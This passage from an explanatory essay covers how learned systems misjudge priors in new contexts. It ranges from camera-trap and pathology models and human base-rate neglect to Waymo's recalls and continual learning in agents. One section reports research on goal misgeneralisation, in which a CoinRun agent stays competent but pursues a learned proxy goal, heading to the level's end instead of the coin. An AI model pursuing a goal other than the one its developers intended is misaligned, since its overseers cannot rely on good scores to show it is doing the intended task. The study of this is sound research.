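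*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) found a similar weakness in networks that identify wild animals in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The network learned from ten cameras in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and in 41% of pictures from nine new cameras in the same region.

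The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new cameras, so Beery and colleagues think a changed base rate is probably not the reason for the extra errors at the new ones. But each camera had its own mix. A network that recognised a hillside could learn which animals to expect there, which would help only on that hillside. Background is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at the old cameras and 20% at the new ones, so moving to a new camera still more than doubled it. Cropped pictures from different cameras still differ in lighting and camera angle.

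Both studies date from 2018, and networks have improved greatly since. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a test in Gabon where a model reached 90% accuracy at 227 camera stations it had not trained on. That is strong, but lower than such models usually score at familiar sites. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) still calls new locations a persistent difficulty.

Differences between hospitals remain a problem for medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the embeddings that such models give to microscope images of tissue. Virchow2 was the only model in which an image's nearest neighbours depended more on the type of cancer than on the hospital. A model can encode the hospital without relying on it, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*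 (2025) reports that the models' classification errors could be traced to misleading resemblances between images from the same hospital. It also summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust but none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings in that comparison did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to remedy the problem by retraining ten of these models.

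Researchers can also look for shortcuts by editing an image. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. In every model tested, this changed the predicted probability of all the other diseases tested. Some of that change may be reasonable, since many lung and heart conditions occur together. A change in the prediction for a hernia because of fluid in the lungs is harder to justify.

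*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) evaluates 15 general vision-language models on 124 kinds of misleading cue. The best model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers built the test from questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so the low scores partly reflect that choice. Training on artificial examples of many misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently because the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general.

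### The question is unlike those in training

A system may know the context and the base rate and still give them the wrong weight, as people do in two opposite ways. In one well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. The prior odds of green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the taxi was green is 41%. Someone who ignores the base rate will say 80%. Several studies have found that people give the base rate too little weight, which psychologists call base rate neglect. But when people draw coloured chips from a bag and judge which kind of bag it is, they tend to change their minds less than the evidence warrants, which is called conservatism.

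Both errors fit into one formula, which adds two weights to the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = αP × log prior odds + αL × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets the weights on the prior (αP) and the likelihood (αL) both to 1. In base rate neglect, αP is below 1, and in conservatism, αL is below 1. These weights describe the errors but do not explain why one person would neglect the prior and another the evidence.

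Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, proposed that people's inference errors depend on what they have practised. Working out every posterior from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the brain learns a direct mapping from questions to answers, as a neural network does. If the mapping has limited capacity, it can't be accurate for every question, and learning makes it most accurate for the common ones. Leaving out a source of information that rarely affected the answer during practice reduces accuracy the least, so the learner will under-react to that source when it does matter.

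Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes an experiment that tested this on 201 people. In each trial, a wheel of fortune selected one of two urns, and someone drew a coloured ball from it. Participants saw the wheel, the contents of both urns and the ball, and judged which urn had been selected. The wheel gave the prior and the ball the evidence.

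For 80 trials, one group had an informative wheel, which favoured one urn with a probability of 70% to 90%, and urns in which the more common colour made up only 50% or 60% of the balls. The wheel could shift the odds by a factor of up to 9 and the ball by at most 1.5, so ignoring the ball reduced accuracy only slightly. The other group had an uninformative wheel and informative urns. Both groups then took the same test. Small neural networks went through the same trials.

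| Weight in the test (1 is ideal) | People, informative wheel in practice | People, informative urns in practice | Networks, informative wheel in practice | Networks, informative urns in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (αP) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Evidence (αL) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

People gave more weight to whichever source had been useful during practice, as the theory predicts. The effect was much smaller in people than in the networks, perhaps because people had a lifetime of other experience and the networks had almost none. A fixed tendency to neglect priors, or to neglect evidence, cannot explain why two groups treated the same test questions differently. But people may have got used to watching the wheel or the urns, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a learned mapping.

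The theory attributes the opposite errors to how psychologists ran their experiments. In many studies of the taxi problem, each person saw just one base rate. A source that never varies can't help predict the answer, so there is no reason to learn to use it. In Dasgupta's simulations, networks that saw only one base rate ignored it, while networks that saw both 85% and 15% gave it some weight, but too little. Fischhoff and colleagues had earlier found that people were also more sensitive to the base rate when they saw more than one. Dasgupta acknowledges that it is extreme to assume people had never met any other base rates.

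In the experiments with chips, people saw many samples of different sizes, some of them nearly conclusive. A network with only two hidden units could not represent the full range of correct answers, so it gave nearly the same answer to all the extreme cases. It therefore under-reacted to evidence, especially when the evidence was strongest. These two patterns are also the main ones in a review of such experiments. A network with eight hidden units gave almost ideal answers, so the errors came from the smaller network's limited capacity.

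The theory may also explain why vision-language models report that a five-legged dog has four legs. In ordinary pictures of dogs, counting the legs almost never changes the answer, so learning to count does little to reduce a model's training error. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a driving system trained in one city, where the rate of pedestrians on each kind of road barely varies, may learn that rate as fixed. It may then adjust too little when data from a new city show a different rate.

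### The learned goal only coincided with the intended one

In all the failures so far, the system misjudges how probable something is, but a system that learns from reward can also learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

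Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

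Such an agent still picks up many coins because they happen to lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. Someone who looked only at the score might conclude that the agent was half succeeding at the intended task.

Having the wrong goal is different from falsely believing that coins are always on the right. A player with that belief would head right but stop for a coin that came into view on the way, because seeing the coin corrects the belief. An agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end has no reason to stop. In the braking example, a wrong belief is an error in the posterior, while a wrong goal is an error in the values assigned to outcomes, which are combined with the posterior to choose an action. Better evidence reduces the error in the posterior but doesn't change those values.

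The distinction between a failure of perception and a false belief is less clear in a real network. Langosco and colleagues allow that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar position, which would be a failure of perception. But they also found that the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there. This looks more like a false belief about where reward comes from.

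But this belief does not fully explain what the agent did. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. If the agent had acted on those values, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it passed through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The part of the network that chose the actions had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

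Langosco and colleagues also tried to calculate whether an agent had learned a wrong goal or was simply incompetent. They compared how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be under an arbitrary rule of movement. They applied this to agents that had failed a task in a small grid world. An agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere had a probability of only 7%. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger than such a grid, so for most systems researchers still have to design situations that reveal the difference, like the permeable wall.

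A little variety in training can be enough to prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

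Suppose that pedestrians in a driving simulator cross only at marked crossings. One policy might learn to avoid hitting pedestrians but also acquire the false belief that they never cross elsewhere. It would not predict someone crossing mid-block, but would brake on detecting them. Another policy might learn only to slow down at crossings. It would drive identically to the first in the simulator, but would not brake for a person mid-block, however clear the view.

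### The system's own actions hide the outcome

Some wrong priors persist because the system never receives the evidence that would correct them. Suppose a car's software estimates a 5% chance that a pedestrian will step out each time it drives down a certain street, as if it had seen this happen once in 20 earlier passes. The true rate is 0.1%, but the car takes a detour whenever the estimate is above 1%, so it never makes the further passes that would lower the estimate.

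After n passes without a pedestrian stepping out, the estimate would be 1 / (20 + n), so 81 such passes would bring it below 1%. At the true rate, the chance of 81 such passes in a row is about 92%. But the car never drives down the street, so n stays at zero and the estimate stays at 5%. More time on other streets won't change this, even though the software updates its estimate correctly.

If the estimate had started too low, the car would have used the street and eventually met a pedestrian. Excessive caution is therefore more likely to last than overconfidence, although an accident may be what corrects the overconfidence.

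Slowing down can also prevent the software from learning how often children run into the road. Suppose it learns only from collisions and can always stop in time at 20 km/h. A month without collisions at that speed is equally probable whether children often run into the road or never do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

A system can also stay overconfident if its own estimates determine which events people check. Suppose that a car's prior for a pedestrian on a freeway is 1 in 10,000, and that it saves a clip for human review only when the posterior is above 10%, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 1,100. Roadworks then raise the true rate to 1 in 500, so 10,000 clips include 20 with a pedestrian. If only one pedestrian in ten gives such strong evidence, the car saves two of those clips and logs the other 18 as empty road. If developers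 retrain the system on this log, it will learn a rate of 1 in 5,000, a tenth of the true rate.

Developers can correct this by also reviewing clips chosen at random. Among 2,500 random clips they should find about five pedestrians, which gives roughly the true rate. Random review would not help the car that avoids the street, because it has no clips of the street. It would have to drive there despite the risk, or learn from cars that already do.

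## What do driverless cars show?

Thousands of driverless cars now carry passengers in American cities, so failures like those in the experiments can also occur on public roads. Most of the public evidence is about Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that runs robotaxis in 15 metropolitan areas.

Outsiders know only roughly how much of Waymo's driving system is learned. The company has described a large trained model that proposes paths and a separate layer that checks them before the car follows them. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, blames some recent errors on a move to an "end-to-end" system, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. But Waymo's recall filings mention features that engineers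 designed for particular situations, such as one that keeps cars from blocking buses.

An incident seldom shows what went wrong. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, the video looks the same whether a learned prediction was wrong, a written rule made the car move, the cameras missed the flashing lights, or a remote worker gave bad advice.

### Stopping for school buses

When children get on or off a school bus, its red lights flash and a sign called a stop arm swings out from its side, and American drivers generally have to stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo in October 2025. NHTSA (2025) described a car that stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side, near students who were getting off.

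Waymo issued a recall that December, which meant a software update because it owns the cars and updates them remotely. It explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way.

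A change in expectations can have this effect even if the rule and how bad each mistake is stay the same. If driving past children is 100 times as bad as holding up a bus, moving is the better choice only when the odds that the bus is waiting for the car exceed 100 to 1. The car therefore stays where it is if its software puts those odds at 20 to 1, but passes the bus if the estimate is 200 to 1.

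Buses are often about to move, but hardly ever with the stop arm out, so the new predictions may not have depended enough on context. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method was learned, so this is only a plausible reading. Its remedy was to stop the system from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over waiting for the school bus. That changes the decision and could work even if the mistaken prediction remained. Waymo also mentioned other improvements around school buses but did not describe them.

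Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor measure of how often Waymo cars passed the stopped school buses they met, because most miles contain no school bus.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. By then, Austin's school district had begun to doubt the company's assurances. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district said Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including five times after Waymo told it that updates had solved the problem. Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, add that Waymo met the district in December to discuss collecting data on the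 buses' light patterns, which suggests that the company was also working on how its cars recognise the signals.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and, after another car had gone by, the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

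The software had evidently treated active signals as a serious possibility, since the car had stopped and sent the question. A remote worker's answer is further evidence, and Bayes' rule can combine it with the rest, including what the car's cameras recorded. A system that just obeys the answer ignores those recordings. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote workers give the wrong answer 1% of the time. A "No" lowers the odds of active signals from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. With children possibly crossing, that may still be too high for the car to proceed.

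The NTSB is still investigating, so it is too early to say which of these Waymo's software did. In the same account, people also broke this rule, as five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo's chief safety officer told Lung and Carlson that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, but testing this requires the number of buses each kind of driver met as well as a count of violations.

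### Did the software fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

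Both statements can be true. If there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 20 in the 30 school weeks after it, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.7. Checking whether the rate fell would require the real numbers, but NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing.

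Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and issue a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays. It is still some evidence, since some school buses carry cameras that film passing cars.

If the incidents had several causes, a fix might well work only in part. For example, telling the car to wait for a bus with active signals doesn't help when a remote worker says the signals are off. NHTSA has requested information but has not found that the fix failed. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also intends to identify what caused the later incidents.

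### One dark traffic light and a dark city

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service until the next day. According to Waymo's explanation, reported by Cyprus Mail, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

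Asking makes sense when one light looks dark on an ordinary day. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 has lost power, and that glare or a passing lorry makes one working signal in 1,000 look dark to the cameras. A signal that looks dark then has only a 9% chance of having lost power. If the car treats it as a four-way stop, it may pull out in front of drivers who have a green light.

When a power cut has put out a third of the signals, the same camera image implies a 99.8% probability that the signal is dark, so a remote worker can add almost nothing. Asking also takes longer. If a team can answer ten questions a minute and 30 arrive each minute, 1,200 cars are waiting after an hour.

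A system could infer the power cut for itself, much as the ideal coin predictor infers that someone has swapped the coins. Suppose a power cut of this size is in progress 0.01% of the time. With the figures above, one signal that looks dark raises the probability of a power cut to about 3%, a second in a row to 90%, and a third to more than 99.9%. This assumes the signals are independent evidence, which they wouldn't be if low sun made a whole street of lights hard to see.

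Waymo released an update that gives its cars "specific power outage context" so that they drive more decisively. The company said it had set up its confirmation procedure early in its service and was adapting it to a larger fleet. Engineers now supply the context c in p(h | c) from outside. This should work well for power cuts, but it only covers contexts that someone has thought to label. Koopman asked how the cars would cope with an earthquake, when dark signals might come with damaged roads and many emergency vehicles. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who once advised the federal regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a disaster.

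### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. A freeway normally has no pedestrians or junctions, but a car has much less time to correct a mistake. With firm braking, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. If a remote worker takes ten seconds to answer a question, a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres before the answer arrives. The software therefore has to recognise a closed lane from far away, where the evidence is weak and its priors matter more.

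Several Waymo cars failed to do so in 2026:

| Date | Place | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Six cases of cars passing ramp closure signs and entering construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | Route 101, near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic |
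| 9 November | Not specified | Three further cases of cars in closed lanes |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said that in the April and May events its system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. This leaves open the most important question here, which is whether the system failed to recognise the zone because its posterior was wrong, or recognised it but drove in to avoid something else because its loss function was wrong. Waymo had access to the cars' records but did not say which cause applied to each of the seven cars in May.

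Another Waymo recall is a clearer case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed but did not stop. The software may have assigned too low a probability to deep water, or treated driving into it as less serious than stopping on a fast road.

Koopman explains the freeway errors by arguing that a system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar, such as a gap between two cones, appears in an unusual context. On most roads, a gap wide enough for a car leads to an open lane, but in a row of cones beside a work site it probably leads to the workers. A network that learned one general expectation about gaps would drive through. This explanation fits the May events well, but Koopman is judging from outside, and a fault in a hand-written priority could produce the same path.

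The events also came in clusters. All 13 in the June recall happened on three dates. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several cars that meet the same row of cones may all make the same mistake. The 13 events are therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to 13. They do show that the errors were repeatable, so a random sensor fault is an unlikely cause.

Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June. It recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then the three on 9 November. Clubic notes that those last three came three days after Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce this risk.

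California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department says the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work, and that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and earlier fixes. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too. It had called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

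On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and that its only measure so far was staying off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update reduced the error rate, because the number of closures its cars passed correctly is not available.

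### When police direct the traffic

The car on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. It tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him. He slowed down and stayed back anyway, because he could draw on what he knew about police in general: an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. One driver's recollection is weak evidence about people, but it illustrates the kind of generalisation that the car failed to make.

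Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, then briefly lost sight of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car had stopped at the officer's signal. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a federal report of what is probably the same crash, at 8 mph in Austin in May, with no reported injuries.

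When a lorry hides a traffic officer from a driverless car, the camera image is about equally likely whether the officer still wants the car to wait or has just waved it on. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the software should keep its earlier belief, weakened only by the chance that the signal has changed since. If officers change their signal every 20 seconds on average, a stop signal has about an 86% chance of still holding after three seconds out of sight. A clear junction is weak evidence that the signal has changed, because officers often stop traffic for something the waiting driver can't see.

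The crash does not show whether the software lost the officer's signal or retained it but gave too much weight to the clear junction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Crash rates compared with those of human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymo reports a better safety record than human drivers. Potter gives the company's latest claims as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

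Waymo counts the crashes on trips with nobody at the wheel and divides them by the miles driven. It compares this rate with one for human drivers in the areas it serves, which is based mainly on police reports and adjusted for unreported minor crashes. The human rate is harder to measure. If Waymo's estimate of it were twice the true rate, the real reduction in injury crashes would be 64% instead of 82%. The estimate would have to be 5.6 times the true rate to remove the difference. The claim that the cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore much more certain than the exact percentage.

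The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo calculated it itself. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Koopman has long argued that the cars have not driven far enough to settle their rate of deaths. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

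Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

An average over all miles also barely reflects what happens in rare contexts. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed lane and is 100 times as dangerous as a normal mile. Closed lanes would then account for only 0.1% of injury crashes, so doubling the danger there would barely change the total. The school bus and closed-lane incidents added nothing to the crash figures because none involved a collision. A fleet can therefore have a very good safety record and very accurate expectations for ordinary streets while its expectations for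 a work site are badly wrong.

### Moving to another country

Moving to another country changes many expectations at once. Traffic at a roundabout comes from the right in Britain and from the left in the United States. A system that had learned only the British pattern might watch the wrong side, like the Nordic drivers who missed the cyclist. Other knowledge should carry over, such as how quickly cars can brake or that a child may follow a ball into the road.

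Wayve, a British company whose driving system is largely learned, reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving data had brought the system's performance in the United States up to its level in Britain. This suggests that the network did not have to relearn driving from scratch. But Wayve did its own testing, and measures of overall performance mostly reflect common situations.

At an average of 25 mph, 500 hours of driving covers 12,500 miles. An event that happens once every 100,000 miles has only about a 12% chance of appearing in that distance. Driving in the home country provides no useful expectation for some of these rare events. British drivers don't have to stop for a school bus that is letting children off, so a system trained in Britain would have to learn the American rule from a few examples, from simulation or from an engineer.

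### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reported that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A human driver would have had many reasons to expect a child in the road.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

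Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. It added that, according to a peer-reviewed model of human responses, an attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The model comes from Waymo researchers led by Johan Engström. In a laboratory, reaction time is counted from when a light comes on, but traffic often has no such obvious starting point. The researchers assume that drivers expect a situation to continue in the usual way, and they time the response from when the scene begins to contradict that expectation. If the surprising evidence builds up slowly, the response takes longer.

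The driver's prior should therefore affect the result. Suppose a driver brakes once the odds of a child stepping out reach 1 to 10, and each tenth of a second of watching the girl multiplies the odds by 10. A driver who starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 brakes after 0.2 seconds. A driver who has noticed the school and starts from odds of 1 to 50 brakes after 0.07 seconds, so at 17 mph the car travels about a metre less before braking. The accuracy of a comparison with an attentive human therefore depends on what it assumes the human already expected.

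The choice of speed matters even more. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo car takes 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human driver takes 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The difference means that the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later. Even with this slower response, a human driver who had approached at 11 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The Waymo car would have stopped in time from 15 mph. These rough figures ignore her own movement, but they show how much a slightly lower speed before she came into view could have achieved.

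Waymo's comparison presumably gives the human driver the same starting speed as the car, so it tests only the response to the girl, not the earlier decision about how fast to drive past a school. Some parents would have driven slower than 17 mph that morning, and others faster.

The car's speed does not show whether it had learned to expect children there. It may have been responding to the queue, the narrow space between vehicles or a rule about school zones. Waymo could test this by comparing its cars' speeds on the same street at drop-off time and on Sundays with similar traffic. It could also replay the approach in a simulator without the crossing guard and the other children, then move the same queue of cars to a street with no school.

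## Can a deployed system revise its priors as a driver does?

A driver who nearly hits a cyclist at a junction on Monday can approach it more carefully on Tuesday. People's expectations seem to keep changing in this way even in trivial tasks. *Learning efficient representations of environmental priors in working memory* (Eissa and Kilpatrick, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which people briefly remembered colours, some of which appeared more often than others. For most participants, a model that updates its expectations after every trial described their errors better than a model with fixed biases.

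A driving network's weights usually stay fixed between releases, an arrangement that *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls "train then deploy". If a car has a near miss at a junction on Monday, it still has the same learned expectations on Tuesday. But developers can train the next release on that near miss, so every car in the fleet can benefit from it, while a driver's near miss mostly teaches that driver.

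### Four ways to change after release

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), describes learning after release with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the network's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that learns from it. A system whose weights never change can still learn by changing s.

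| Method | What changes | How soon | What the system may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The input | At once | Everything, when the information leaves the input |
| Stored memories | Notes or records outside the network | Usually after each task | Details that the notes leave out |
| Updating weights during use | Some of the weights | While the system reads its input | Details that the weights cannot hold |
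| Retraining on fleet or user data | Many or all of the weights | At the next release | Older skills |

In-context learning is the fastest method, but *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that language models still fail to use some of the information in long inputs. In-context learning also cannot produce some priors. For example, Genewein and colleagues' networks could not acquire the two-coin prior from any series of tosses.

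Test-time training, which updates a model's weights during use, is one way to handle long inputs. As a language model reads, it trains on predicting the next word, so that what it has read becomes part of its weights. A standard transformer looks back over the whole input at each step, which takes longer as the input grows. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) reports that its method was 2.7 times as fast as a standard transformer on inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Feng and colleagues adapt weights that ordinary language models already have, so developers need not train a new design from scratch. But the system learns from one job to the next only if it keeps the changes, and a car that reset its weights after adapting to snow on one trip would have to adapt again on the next.

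The effects of retraining last longer, but retraining can erase what a network learned earlier. Researchers showed in 1989 that this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, can occur when a network is trained on one task after another. A driving network retrained only on summer recordings might lose its ability to drive on ice.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting by having a language model teach itself. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees an expert's demonstration in its input. The other copy, the student, doesn't see the demonstration and learns to answer as the teacher would. The student trains on its own answers, so the training stays close to what it already does. The student learned new tasks better than a model that imitated the demonstrations directly, and it forgot much less. One model could also learn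 several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers caused more forgetting than training on the student's own answers. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites later work in which forgetting increased even though the model trained on its own answers. Developers who retrain a driving system therefore still need to test it on old situations as well as new ones.

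### What agents learn from stored experience

Most recent research on agents leaves the weights unchanged and improves the stored memories. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent that relies on what it learned in pretraining will do badly, so any improvement has to come from playing.

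Agents played each game five or ten times in a row. When the Kimi K3 model kept no record of earlier attempts, its score rose by only 0.3 points between the early and late attempts. With complete records of those attempts in its input, its score rose by 16.9 points. Kimi K3 also did at least as well with complete records as with four methods that turn experience into lessons, instructions or procedures. Claude Opus 5, however, scored higher with two of those methods than with complete records.

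Summaries can state a general rule based on too little evidence. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one combination failed, and the agent's notes then ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. Such a rule acts as a near-zero prior that those combinations will work. It also keeps the agent from trying them, so the agent, like the car that never drives down a street it rates as dangerous, doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the rule.

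In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout can change between attempts while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved in these games with and without such changes. With the changes, Claude Opus 5's average gain per attempt fell only from 4.10 to 3.51 points, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the games changed. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position out of habit after the menu had changed, while others worked out why a choice had succeeded and looked for the same conditions elsewhere.

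Li and colleagues report that the best human players had an average peak score of 84.3, against 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favours people, because the human figure is based on the best of 21 to 30 players in each game, while the agents' figure is an average over their trials. Across all attempts, the same human players averaged 53.5 and the best agent averaged 62.3.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments from one profession. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback.

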